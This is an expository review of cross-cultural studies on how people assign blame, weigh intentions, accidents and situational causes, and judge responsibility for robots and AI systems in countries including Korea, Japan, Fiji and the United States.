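People can also pass on responsibility through a family, where nobody holds an office. To explore this, two psychologists asked 649 Americans and 641 South Koreans about a lawyer called Brian, who had won the lottery and wanted to give $10,000 to charity. The Korean version used Korean names and an equivalent sum. Decades earlier, a factory owner called Sam had exploited a poor family, and two of its youngest members had died working for him. Participants divided Brian's donation between an international fund for hungry children and the education of the family's descendants, who were still poor.

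Depending on the version of the story, Sam was Brian's grandfather by blood, by adoption or through his grandmother's remarriage, or was not related to him. In half the versions, Sam's money had also helped Brian go to college. Koreans gave the descendants an average of $6,996, and Americans gave $5,647. When asked how responsible Brian should feel, on a scale from 1 to 5, Koreans averaged 2.90 and Americans 2.03. The researchers added this question partway through the American survey, and only 285 Americans answered it.

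In both countries, people gave the descendants more if Brian had benefited from Sam's money. They also gave more if Sam was his biological grandfather ($6,875) than if the two were unrelated ($5,859). Family ties did not matter more to Koreans than to Americans, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Koreans held Brian more responsible than Americans did even when he was unrelated to Sam and had received nothing from him.

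Shared family membership does not easily explain this. If Koreans were harsher because they saw Brian and his grandfather as one group, the gap between the countries should have shrunk when the two men were strangers. Koreans did report feeling slightly more at one with their own families, but this did not explain the difference either. Koreans may have felt that anyone with money to spare should help repair a known injustice. They may also have preferred helping a local family to giving to an international fund, which would raise the donations but not necessarily the responsibility ratings.

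The study therefore provides little support for extending proxy blame to relatives. Brian does not represent his family the way a principal represents a school, and people can want him to make amends without thinking he deserves criticism.

### Groups and institutions

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Culture and institutional agency*, studied whether people think an organisation can have wishes, intentions and responsibilities of its own, as a person can. Across three studies, this idea was more prominent in the minds of American participants than of Chinese participants. The difference appeared whether the researchers put an individual, a group and an institution in the same story or in separate ones. This result counts against interpreting the earlier findings as a sign that East Asians see organisations as agents while Americans see only individuals that way.

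Their finding is compatible with the earlier research if a group differs from an institution. A work team is a set of people who deal with one another, and someone who thinks of a team usually thinks of its members. A bank has staff, but it is also a legal entity that can own property and sign contracts, and it remains the same bank after every employee has left. Lu and colleagues report that people's beliefs about institutions resemble the way lawyers talk about institutional responsibility. Someone could find it natural to say that a bank wanted something and still doubt that a group of friends has a will of its own.

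In an American study reported by the Yale Daily News, researchers asked people outside Yale's dining halls about individuals and large organisations, including corporations. Respondents tended to attribute desires and intentions to an organisation even when its members did not share them.

Much of the evidence on groups does not cover companies or other institutions. In *Culture, essentialism, and agency*, Kashima, Kashima and colleagues (2005) asked 882 students in eight countries and territories how normal it sounded to say that a person, a family, a group of friends or a society "intended", "decided" or "wanted" something. Students in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong gave all four similar ratings. Students in the United States, Britain, Australia, Belgium and Germany gave societies lower ratings than individuals, but they readily described families and friends in these terms. The study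 shows that Westerners hesitate to treat a whole society as an agent, but it did not ask about companies such as airlines.

The distinction may also help explain the results for leaders. Americans gave the companies by the lake in Zemba's stories an average responsibility rating of 7.67 out of 10, not far below the Japanese average of 8.37. The two countries differed much more in their ratings of the executives. Perhaps Americans who see a company as an agent in its own right can blame the company alone, while Japanese observers who see it as a group of people expect one of them to take responsibility. This is a guess, because Lu's participants were Chinese rather than Japanese and Zemba's team did not ask whether people saw the companies as groups or institutions.

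## Situational explanation and blame in Seoul and Los Angeles

The Japanese students in Zemba's school lunch story gave some blame to a principal who had not caused the poisoning. Judgments of cause and blame could also differ if people fully blame someone for an act that they attribute to circumstances. Defence lawyers often hope that jurors who attribute a crime to circumstances will blame the defendant less. At Lee Boyd Malvo's trial for the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, which killed ten people, his lawyer argued that an older man, John Allen Muhammad, had indoctrinated him and trained him to shoot.

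*Not That Important Why You Did It* (Park, Vepachedu and colleagues, 2025) reviews criminal justice research that supports the lawyer's reasoning. People who explain a crime by the offender's character tend to blame the offender more, punish more harshly and expect less from rehabilitation. East Asians on average give more weight to circumstances than Americans do, so if this pattern held everywhere, they should blame wrongdoers less. Yet several studies have found that they blame and punish at least as much as Americans do.

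### Six misdeeds in two cities

In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, recruited on the street in the summer of 2016. They mainly tested "moral parochialism", the idea that people condemn a misdeed less if it happens far away, long ago or with the approval of local leaders. They also asked what had caused each misdeed, so the study shows whether people who cite the situation judge the act less severely.

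An interviewer read participants six stories, each about a man who did something plainly unjust. The men cheated a stranger at a market, beat a wife without provocation, hit a friend who had hurt them by accident, stole a stranger's money, spread a false rumour that someone was a thief, or started a fight and bribed a witness to lie about it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). They then used the same scale to estimate how the man's community would see him as a person.

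The interviewer later went through the stories again and asked two questions about causes. The first was whether the act was caused by the kind of person the man was or by the situation, on a scale from 1 (completely the person) to 9 (completely the situation). The second was how many people would have done the same in exactly that situation, from 1 ("almost no one") to 9 ("almost anyone"). The table gives the averages across all six stories.

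| Question (scale of 1 to 9) | Los Angeles | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad was the act? | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| How would his community see him? | 2.43 | 2.59 |
| Did the person or the situation cause it? | 3.40 | 7.06 |
| Would others have done the same? | 4.13 | 7.09 |

People in Seoul and Los Angeles differed by more than three standard deviations on whether the situation caused the act, about four times the usual threshold for a large effect, but they barely differed on how bad the act was. The story about the man who beat his wife produced the widest gap in explanation (6.85 in Seoul, 2.48 in Los Angeles) but no reliable difference in judgments of wrongness. Those judgments differed reliably only for the story about the man who hit his friend, where people in Seoul considered the act less wrong.

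The stories may have hidden a difference. An average of 2 is close to the bottom of the scale, so people who excused the men a little had few ways to show it. Holbrook and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous wrongs, and suggest that explanations might matter more when an act is morally ambiguous.

The study also measured wrongness rather than blame, and wrongness depends mainly on the agent's state of mind. A thief driven by poverty still means to steal, so an observer could consider the theft just as wrong but blame the thief less. The question about reputation comes closer to measuring blame, but participants had to guess what others would think. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a reputation is useful whatever caused the misdeed, since someone whose situation led him to steal may well face a similar situation again.

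Among participants in Los Angeles, those who put more weight on the situation tended to judge the acts less bad, but the correlation was weak (0.23) and could have been due to chance. Among participants in Seoul, the correlation was close to zero. However, average scores on the question about the situation were so similar in Seoul (a standard deviation of 0.62, compared with 1.42 in Los Angeles) that any link would have been hard to detect.

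The answers from Seoul were also uniform across stories. The average rating for the situation stayed between 6.85 and 7.24, whether the man had beaten his wife or spread a rumour. Participants may have had a settled belief in the power of circumstances, but they may also have understood the translated question or used the scale differently. The researchers did have a bilingual assistant translate the Korean text back into English as a check.

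One finding suggests that situational thinking may soften moral judgment after all. People in both cities judged the acts less harshly when the researchers set them in a distant society or the distant past, and the difference was larger in Seoul. But local leaders' approval of an act is also part of the situation, and people in the two cities responded to it similarly. An earlier study had found the same pattern in a Ukrainian town compared with California, and Holbrook and colleagues know of no evidence that western Ukrainians favour situational explanations.

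### Punishment and social harmony

*A World of Blame to Go Around* (Feinberg and colleagues, 2019) studied blame and punishment more directly, comparing Chinese and American participants. According to Park and colleagues, the Chinese participants blamed and punished offenders at least as much as the Americans did, even though Chinese people generally tend to cite the situation when explaining behavior. Feinberg's team proposed that Americans based their judgments on how far the offender had acted of their own free will, while Chinese participants cared more about how much the act would disrupt social harmony.

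If a man robs a neighbour because he has lost his job, an American who follows the first approach would ask whether the man had a real choice, and would blame him less if unemployment had left him few options. A Chinese observer who follows the second would ask what the robbery did to trust in the neighbourhood. Unemployment explains the robbery but does not repair that trust, so this observer could cite the man's situation and still want a severe punishment.

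A later comparison supports the finding about punishment but raises doubts about the explanation. Ye and Wang (2025), in *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation*, gave 104 Chinese and 100 American participants four stories about crimes, such as a robbery and a poisoning. Participants imagined earning 100 units of money a day and said how much they would donate towards a lawyer to get the offender punished and, separately, towards a lawyer to get the victim compensated. Chinese participants offered more for both, and their more collectivist values statistically accounted for part of the difference.

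Some participants read about mild harm and others about severe harm. They rated the victim's harm at 5.07 and 8.36 out of 10, respectively, but severity did not reliably change how much either national group offered to donate. If Chinese participants punish in proportion to social disruption, worse crimes should presumably have drawn larger donations. The result does not refute Feinberg's account, since a worse injury to one victim may not disrupt a community much more, and Ye and Wang did not measure perceived disruption. Their Chinese participants may also have been more willing to pay for a stranger's legal case, which would raise both kinds of donation even if they did not judge the offender more harshly.

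Another possible explanation is self-criticism. Salvador, White and Ai (2024), in *Who Is Your Biggest Critic?*, asked 1,563 people to imagine that they or someone else had done something immoral. Chinese participants punished immoral acts more than European Americans did. The researchers attributed this to a weaker desire among Chinese participants to see themselves favourably, because these participants expected immoral acts to do more damage to their self-esteem. This explanation does not require them to think about social harmony.

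In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Canadians generally judged a fictional woman called Barbara more harshly than Chinese participants did, although the gap depended on what she had intended. This result contradicts any theory that predicts Chinese participants will always judge more harshly.

### The weight given to a cause

Park and colleagues propose a different answer to the puzzle, in which culture changes how much an explanation affects blame as well as which explanation people choose. Their first study measured self-construal, which is how people see themselves in relation to others. People with an independent self-construal see themselves mainly as separate agents, while those with an interdependent one see themselves mainly as part of relationships and groups. The researchers subtracted each person's interdependence score from their independence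 score.

The 223 participants in this study, all in the United States, were recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read four short descriptions of immoral acts, such as stealing a cousin's credit card and using it, and four of moral acts. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much blame each offender deserved. They then saw each act again and chose between "This person is the type to do this" and "There are situations that could lead this person to do this".

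The researchers coded the first answer as +1 and the second as −1, then estimated how much blame rose with each one-point increase in the code. This slope was 0.42 for people one standard deviation more independent than average, and 0.20 for people one standard deviation more interdependent. Moving from the situational answer to the dispositional one is a change of two points, so the estimated increase in blame is twice the slope:

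- more independent people: 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 points
- more interdependent people: 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 points

Both groups blamed offenders more when they attributed the act to the offender's character. The increase was roughly twice as large among the more independent people, but still less than one point on a seven-point scale.

Self-construal made almost no difference to the overall level of blame in this study. If an independent person chooses the dispositional answer and an interdependent person chooses the situational one, the slopes therefore imply that the independent person would assign about 0.6 points more blame (0.42 plus 0.20). The gap would be about 0.84 if the interdependent person gave causes as much weight as the independent person did. The lower weight thus narrows the expected gap, but it cannot explain why participants in some Asian samples assign more blame. Park and colleagues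 acknowledge that the reasons for greater punitiveness remain speculative.

The same pattern appeared when the team compared ethnic groups. In a study of students at the University of Texas at Dallas, 91 European Americans and 76 East Asian Americans rated causes on a seven-point scale from situation to person. Each point closer to the person end of the scale raised blame by 0.38 points among European Americans and 0.23 among East Asian Americans. The East Asian Americans also assigned slightly more blame overall (5.47 versus 5.24).

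Two further studies used crimes from an FBI handbook and an 11-step scale of punishments, from none to life in prison without parole. Both measured personal and situational causes on separate scales. In the larger study, each extra point in favour of personal causes raised punishment by 0.27 steps among European Americans and 0.13 among Asian and Asian American participants. The difference between the groups was greatest for severe crimes and unreliable for mild ones. Results for other judgments were less consistent. For example, the two groups relied on causes to a similar extent when predicting whether offenders would reoffend after completing their punishment and rehabilitation.

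The samples limit what these studies can establish about East Asia. Every study took place in the United States, and several relied wholly or partly on students. About 65% of the people in the self-construal study were white, so it mainly compares Americans who view themselves in different ways. In the larger punishment study, nearly three-quarters of the Asian group identified as South Asian, and a South Asian student in Texas might weigh causes quite differently from someone in Seoul.

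Participants also assigned blame or punishment before they explained the act, so some may have picked a cause to justify their judgment. Park and colleagues note that Americans may feel a stronger need to make their answers consistent. If so, the tighter link between explanation and blame among European Americans could come from justifying blame afterwards rather than from using causes to decide it. Researchers could test this by giving each participant a randomly chosen cause before asking about blame.

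The stories gave readers little information about circumstances, and the groups mostly did not differ in which explanations they favoured. Park and colleagues cite other research with more obvious pressures, in which Chinese participants judged someone who committed fraud as less immoral if there had been strong outside pressure, such as a supervisor's request. In another study they cite, researchers first led people to think about both kinds of cause, and interdependent participants then relied more on situational explanations than independent participants did when assigning blame. These findings seriously challenge any general claim that interdependent people care less about causes. Such people may give a circumstance much more weight when the story describes it than when they have to imagine it.

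Salvador and colleagues report that dispositional explanations predicted punishment regardless of culture. This result is consistent with the claim by Park's team that both groups take causes into account, but it does not support the idea that culture changes how much they do so.

### Explaining without excusing

People who cite the situation and still assign full blame are not necessarily inconsistent. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argued in 1994 that a cause is not in itself an excuse, and that causing an act is different from compelling it. Poverty may help explain a theft even if the thief could have chosen not to steal. Being forced at gunpoint also explains a theft, but most people would excuse a thief who was compelled in that way.

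In practice, though, explanations do seem to make people more lenient. Miller, Gordon and Buddie found in three exploratory studies, reported in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*, that explaining why people had done harm led to more condoning attitudes towards them. Among Americans, a person's answer about cause therefore partly indicates how much they will blame the offender. The averages from Seoul and Los Angeles are a much poorer guide to blame, because people in the two cities disagreed widely about causes but hardly at all about wrongness.

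Answers about cause may also contain a moral judgment. *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (2023) compared China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, using stories in which two people of different rank made a decision together. In all five countries, the pair's ranks and their duties to care for others affected how participants judged each person's causal role and how much they blamed each one. Someone who says that a manager caused an accident may partly mean that the manager had a duty to prevent it.

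None of these studies covered software, but the same ambiguity could affect responsibility labels for AI failures. If an annotator says that Railway's interface caused the PocketOS deletion, a developer cannot tell whether the annotator blames Railway, excuses PocketOS or means only that the interface made the deletion possible. To find out, the developer would need to ask a separate question about blame that names each party.

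## Intentions, accidents and outcomes in small-scale societies

Most research on attribution compares North Americans with East Asians. People in both regions generally live in large states whose courts consider what a defendant intended, so a habit they share may not be universal. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented the same stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza (hunter-gatherers in Tanzania), the Himba (herders in Namibia) and villagers who fish and farm on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

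### The same stories in ten societies

The stories covered four misdeeds: hitting someone, poisoning a village's water, stealing a bag and eating a forbidden food. The researchers varied the culprit's reasons. In one version of the theft, a man took someone else's bag on purpose, and in another he mistook it for his own. Two other versions left out his intention and gave only a motive for taking the bag, such as having seen expensive things in it, or a reason not to take it. Each participant heard four stories and rated, on five-point scales, how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

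Across all ten societies, a bad intention or motive multiplied the odds of a rating one step harsher by about five. For example, if an accident had a 50% chance of the harsher rating, a deliberate act would have an 83% chance. The multiplier was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, and that effect could have been due to chance.

Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no reliable overall effect among the Himba and the Yasawans. The Himba, the Yasawans and the Hadza gave it little or no weight even for theft and poisoning, the misdeeds that participants across the ten societies considered most harmful to the victim.

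In another set of stories, a man hit someone for different reasons. Every society largely excused him if he acted in self-defence, or if he had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. None excused him if he believed, unlike his neighbours, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. The societies disagreed about insanity and honest mistakes, such as hitting someone to break up what looked like a fight but was only play. These two excuses greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but did not reduce it in Yasawa.

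Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that such ratings are comparable. Yasawans gave every misdeed in the first set of stories the same mild rating, and may have thought that the proper answer was to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also set among strangers, while nearly everyone in Yasawa knows everyone else. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain some, much or all of the variation. But Yasawans did judge self-defence and necessity more leniently than other reasons for hitting someone, so they weren't choosing the middle every time.

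### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

Anthropologists report that people in many Pacific societies regard other minds as unknowable and avoid discussing what others think, a norm they call "opacity of mind". *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard et al., 2019) tested whether this norm, rather than a general concern for the group, makes Yasawans focus on outcomes. The study compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians, descendants of indentured labourers from India. Indo-Fijians live under the same government and also depend heavily on relatives, but do not have this norm. Another 561 participants came from the United States and Canada.

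The team added stories about failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none. An accident is the reverse, so comparing the two shows whether a bad intention or a bad outcome matters more. The table gives differences in points on scales from −2 to +2.

| Comparison | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of a failed attempt, compared with an accident | 0.20 less | 0.85 more | 0.50 more |
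| Punishment for a failed attempt, compared with an accident | 0.15 less | 0.55 more | 0.46 more |
| Badness of an intentional violation, compared with an accident | 0.29 more | 1.36 more | 0.66 more |
| Punishment for an intentional violation, compared with an accident | 0.39 more | 1.18 more | 0.40 more |

Only Yasawans considered accidents worse than failed attempts, though the difference was small and, for punishment, uncertain. The contrast with Indo-Fijians is evidence against the idea that collectivism alone leads people to discount intentions. Yasawans still judged intentional violations more harshly than accidents, and when deciding on punishment, they distinguished between the two about as much as North Americans did.

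Yasawans may also have doubted that the accidents were accidents. When the researchers asked whether the culprit had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans' average answer was close to the midpoint, while the other groups leaned clearly towards "accident". McNamara and colleagues note that Yasawans, who believe in sorcery, attribute some illnesses and deaths to other people's hidden intentions. Someone who suspects a hidden motive can care a great deal about intent and still punish an apparent accident harshly.

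In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them, then judged a story. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions, and nearly one point more deserving of punishment. Canadians' judgments barely differed between the two groups. The researchers concluded that Yasawans can readily use intentions once something draws attention to them. But participants had just considered whether God punishes bad thoughts, which may have suggested that a bad intention deserves punishment. Given the failed priming experiments in Hong Kong, this result also needs repeating.

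### Kinship or context

*Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) explains the variation by how far family ties organise a society. Where people depend on a dense network of relatives and follow strict rules, an observer can predict much of what someone will do from that person's role, so working out their private thoughts takes effort and adds little. Knowing who means well is more useful where people choose their friends and business partners.

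In the ten societies, people excused accidents and mistakes less where kinship was tighter, as this theory predicts. But ten societies is a very small sample for testing the theory, and they differ in much besides kinship. Curtin's team also searched historical descriptions of other societies for strict liability, meaning the same penalty whether or not the person intended the harm. They found it in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information, mostly for killings.

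In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about mental states. They propose that the weight of intention depends on who caused the harm, what they did and why someone is judging them. People everywhere tend to give intentions less weight when they judge a group, when the act was inherently dangerous, or when the aim is to repair relationships. Villagers who rely on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything in the supply, so they may condemn an accidental poisoning as negligence. In Malle's path model, they would be judging that the person who caused it had a duty to take more care.

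Americans also disregard intention in some contexts. Barrett and Saxe cite research in which American students held a truck driver who hit a cyclist more liable if the trip was for business. American courts can make someone compensate a victim without finding malice, and reserve punitive damages for worse conduct. Enga village courts in Papua New Guinea often ignore intent for first offences in order to restore peace, but hand serious or repeat offenders over to formal courts, which require evidence of intent.

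The statistics from the ten societies support a weaker version of this argument. The effect of intention varied about equally between societies and between misdeeds (variances of 0.26 and 0.25), so neither culture nor context clearly mattered more. Barrett and Saxe point out that combinations of society and misdeed explained about twice as much variation as differences between societies in the effect of intention, but the larger figure measures how harshly each society judged each misdeed, whatever the culprit intended.

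### Fault and danger in Madagascar

Fieldwork in Madagascar shows that one community can treat intention as decisive for some wrongs and irrelevant for others. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) draw on years of living among people in three regions. When they asked about someone who broke a neighbour's bucket, people said the culprit must replace it whether the act was accidental or deliberate. An apology and a new bucket would settle an accident, but a deliberate act would lead to a fight and a hearing before the village assembly, which might impose further compensation.

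Incest, by contrast, threatens everyone. People call it *loza*, or calamity, and expect crops to fail, canoes to overturn and children to die, even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community has to help repair the damage through costly rituals. Astuti and Bloch told some people about siblings who were separated at birth, met as adults and slept together. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their families.

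Intention therefore determined fault but did not reduce the danger. Astuti and Bloch think the danger seems so great because incest threatens kinship, and with it the rules that hold society together. Their evidence comes from conversation and observation, so it cannot show how common these views are. It does reveal a weakness in rating scales, since a person who rates an act "very bad" may mean that its consequences were terrible, without blaming anyone.

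Food taboos inherited from ancestors fall in between. Fifteen adults heard about an abandoned baby, raised by people who did not know which foods his birth parents' ancestors had forbidden. Twelve said eating those foods would not harm him, because he did not know about the taboo. The other three thought he might become ill or mad anyway.

### The goal and the act

Intention also has parts that people can weigh differently. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* distinguishes distal intent, which is having the larger goal in mind while acting, from proximal intent, which is performing the physical act with awareness and control. A woman has only distal intent if her husband happens to die of an allergy while she is thinking about murdering him. She has only proximal intent if she deliberately pours what turns out to be the fatal poison while her mind is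 on something else.

The first experiment gave stories like these to students in Canada and China. The second, run online, gave North American and South Asian adults stories about a man whose former girlfriend dies. Participants rated the culprit's responsibility, blame and intent, and how negatively the culprit should be judged, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

| What the culprit had in mind | Canadian (0–5) | Chinese (0–5) | North American (0–6) | South Asian (0–6) |
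|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the goal and the act | 4.74 | 4.10 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Mainly the goal | 4.38 | 3.61 | 4.61 | 4.10 |
| Mainly the act | 3.73 | 4.19 | 3.52 | 4.25 |
| Neither | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.38 | 3.86 |

In both experiments, North Americans were harsher when the culprit was thinking mainly of the goal, and the Asian participants were harsher when the culprit was focused on the act. Two of these four differences were only borderline. The researchers also recruited the South Asian sample by mistake, after forgetting to restrict an online survey to North Americans, and its members were about seven years younger on average.

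Chinese students were much more lenient than Canadians when the culprit was thinking of neither the goal nor the act. This does not fit the simple view that Westerners judge intentions and Asians judge outcomes.

### A broken gift and a storm in Tonga

People can also disagree about whether anyone is responsible for an event. For *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany*, Bender, Spada and colleagues (2012) gave stories to 254 pupils at a German school and 65 at a Tongan one. In two of the stories, a boy called Tom drops a gift and it breaks, either because another boy pushes him or because he stumbles. Pupils rated what was responsible and how Tom would feel on five-point scales, scored here from 0 to 4.

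Averaged over the two stories, Tongans held circumstances more responsible than Germans did (2.25 versus 1.58). They expected Tom to feel more shame (2.21 versus 1.19) and slightly less anger (3.05 versus 3.47). Germans' ratings of his feelings depended more on who had caused the accident, while Tongans' depended more on the damage.

In another story, a storm ruined a party. The researchers meant the storm to be an event that no one caused, but many Tongans attributed it to God, so they gave more responsibility to someone other than the host (1.60 against 0.71). Germans mostly held circumstances responsible, yet expected the host to be very angry (3.38). Anger about a harm is therefore weak evidence that someone has found a culprit. People may also disagree about what counts as "circumstances" when a questionnaire offers that answer.

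### Disagreement over accidental harm

People who weigh intentions and outcomes differently can still agree about harm that someone meant to cause, because both the intention and the outcome are bad. Failed attempts involve a bad intention but cause no damage. Among harms that have actually happened, people should therefore disagree most about accidents, where the outcome is bad but the intention is not.

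The proximal and distal intent study describes an earlier experiment that found this pattern. Hindus and Protestants gave similar punishments for an intentional killing, but Hindus punished an unintentional one more severely. In Fiji, Yasawans wanted accidents punished 0.72 points more harshly than Indo-Fijians did, but the two groups differed by less than 0.1 points on intentional violations and failed attempts. Part of the gap on accidents may reflect how the groups used the scale, because Indo-Fijians were also much more willing to reward people who had done nothing wrong.

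Attention, as well as culture, affects how people judge accidents. Kupfer and colleagues review experiments in which people judged harms while doing another demanding task. They could still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judged it more harshly than people who could concentrate. Their judgments of failed attempts to harm did not change.

Nobody at PocketOS, Railway or Anthropic wanted the database deleted, so the case resembles an accident, although people dispute whether a coding agent can intend anything. If these findings apply to annotation, raters from different societies should disagree more about blame for such failures than for deliberate misuse.

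## Blame for machines compared across countries

Many people blame machines, though philosophers may doubt that a machine can deserve blame. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviews American studies in which about two-thirds of participants readily blamed a robot for its decision in a moral dilemma. The rest objected that robots have no conscience, or that they only follow programs written by people, who should be blamed instead.

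Researchers have since compared such judgments across countries, using scenarios about a robot in a coal mine, an AI bomber pilot, a chatbot, driverless cars and an AI that advises drone operators.

### A robot in a coal mine

Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect judgments about what a robot *should* do more than judgments about how much blame it deserves. They think people decide what a robot should do by drawing on local customs and religion, which vary. To decide how much blame it deserves, they think, people work out causes, intentions and reasons in much the same way everywhere. Malle, a member of the team, also helped develop the path model, which describes those steps.

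The main experiment compared 786 students in Japan with 499 online workers in the United States. Participants read about a runaway train that was about to kill four miners. In some versions a repairman, and in others a robot, could stop the train by opening a chute to drop coal onto the tracks, but another miner would fall through the chute and die. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated the blame on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible".

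The repairman and the robot received almost equal blame for opening the chute (41.2 and 42.4 points). The robot received more blame than the repairman for leaving it shut (23.7 against 14.3). Komatsu and colleagues suggest that observers can easily imagine why a person would hesitate to kill someone, but find a robot's hesitation harder to justify. In the path model, a good reason lowers blame, and observers may think only the person had one.

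The extra blame for the robot did not differ reliably between the countries. It was larger in Japan (*d* = 0.42) than in the United States (*d* = 0.24), where it could have been due to chance. Earlier American results with the same story showed a larger difference (*d* = 0.43). People who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that it stayed shut had the clearest reason to object, and in both countries they gave the robot about 17 points more blame than the repairman. The two countries therefore probably share the pattern, even though the main American result is weak.

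The countries differed more in other respects. Japanese students assigned less blame overall (26.6 points, against 36.5 for Americans). They were also more willing to let the robot open the chute (50.6%) than the repairman (39.7%), while Americans were about equally willing in both cases (54.8% and 56.8%). The team had predicted this from Japan's lower relational mobility. Sacrificing someone may seem worse where people keep the same relationships for life, but a robot has no such relationships to betray. The team's first experiment gives this idea less support, because 503 Japanese adults who read about a railway switch instead of a chute gave the robot about as much extra leeway as Americans had in an older study.

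Japanese participants were also more willing to judge a robot morally at all. Of those who read about the robot, 18.7% objected to treating it as a target of moral judgment, compared with 25.1% of Americans. The Japanese students attributed more feeling and more thought to robots, but these ratings did not account for the difference, contrary to the popular explanation that Japanese people judge robots differently because they see them as similar to humans. The Japanese students' average age was 21 and the Americans' was 37, so age or student life may explain some of the gaps between the samples.

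### A war crime by a human or an AI pilot

Some philosophers worry about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm that no human could have controlled, so nobody can justly be blamed. Robert Sparrow illustrated the problem with an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. John Danaher added that people would still want to punish someone and might choose the wrong target.

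In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example into a vignette and gave it to 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the bombing was, then how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

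They considered the bombing about equally wrong whichever pilot carried it out, but whom they held morally responsible depended on the pilot. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*.

| Moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot, compared with human pilot | 0.62 lower | 0.80 lower | 1.22 lower |
| General, if the pilot was an AI rather than a human | 0.58 higher | 0.70 higher | 0.73 higher |

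The gap between the pilots was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States. However, only about 40 to 60 people in each country read each version, and a test of whether the gap varied between the three countries fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.088). Japan's gap was between those of the two Western countries, so the order doesn't suggest a divide between East and West.

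Participants held the AI partly responsible, with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the midpoint in Japan. Japanese participants may be slower to dismiss a robot as a target of moral judgment, as the mining experiment found, but here they were not especially ready to hold a machine responsible.

Participants in all three countries held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together hardly changed, so participants seem to have shifted some of it from the pilot to the general. Even so, they held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself.

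Japanese participants held General Smith clearly responsible whichever pilot he sent, whereas Americans and Germans did so only when he sent the AI. However, the effect of the AI pilot on ratings of his responsibility did not differ reliably between countries. The Japanese responses look a little like the proxy blame that Japanese students gave a new school principal, although the general sent the aircraft and so contributed to the deaths in a way the principal had not contributed to the food poisoning.

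Kneer and Christen did not ask about the company that built the aircraft, or about punishment. Their results therefore show that people look for someone to hold responsible, which is only part of Danaher's argument. They cite an experiment by Feier and others in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

### Disinformation in a blog post

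Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it online. In the harmful version, the post is full of disinformation. Robin either wrote it by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. Participants rated how much blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

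The table shows how much using AI changed the average blame, compared with writing by hand.

| Country | Standard chatbot | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.4 more | 13.2 more |
| United States | 5.5 more | 2.7 more |
| China | 3.1 less | 2.2 more |

Only the British increases were statistically significant. Singapore is missing because a programming error meant that people in the no-AI group saw information about chatbots before giving their ratings.

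Participants in none of the three countries reliably treated AI as an excuse. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." In the helpful version, where the post was full of useful information, using a standard chatbot lowered Robin's credit by 18.5 points in Britain, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. Earp and colleagues call this pattern a credit–blame asymmetry, in which people who use AI get less credit for good results but are still blamed for bad ones.

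Britain's results differ from those of the other countries, and neither individualism nor any other contrast between East and West predicts the difference between Britain and the United States. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between these two countries is unlikely to be due to chance for the personalised model, but could be for the standard chatbot. The researchers, who had not planned to compare countries, tentatively suggest that some participants may have assumed a personalised model had picked up errors from Robin's earlier work. That would not explain why British participants also assigned more blame for using a standard chatbot.

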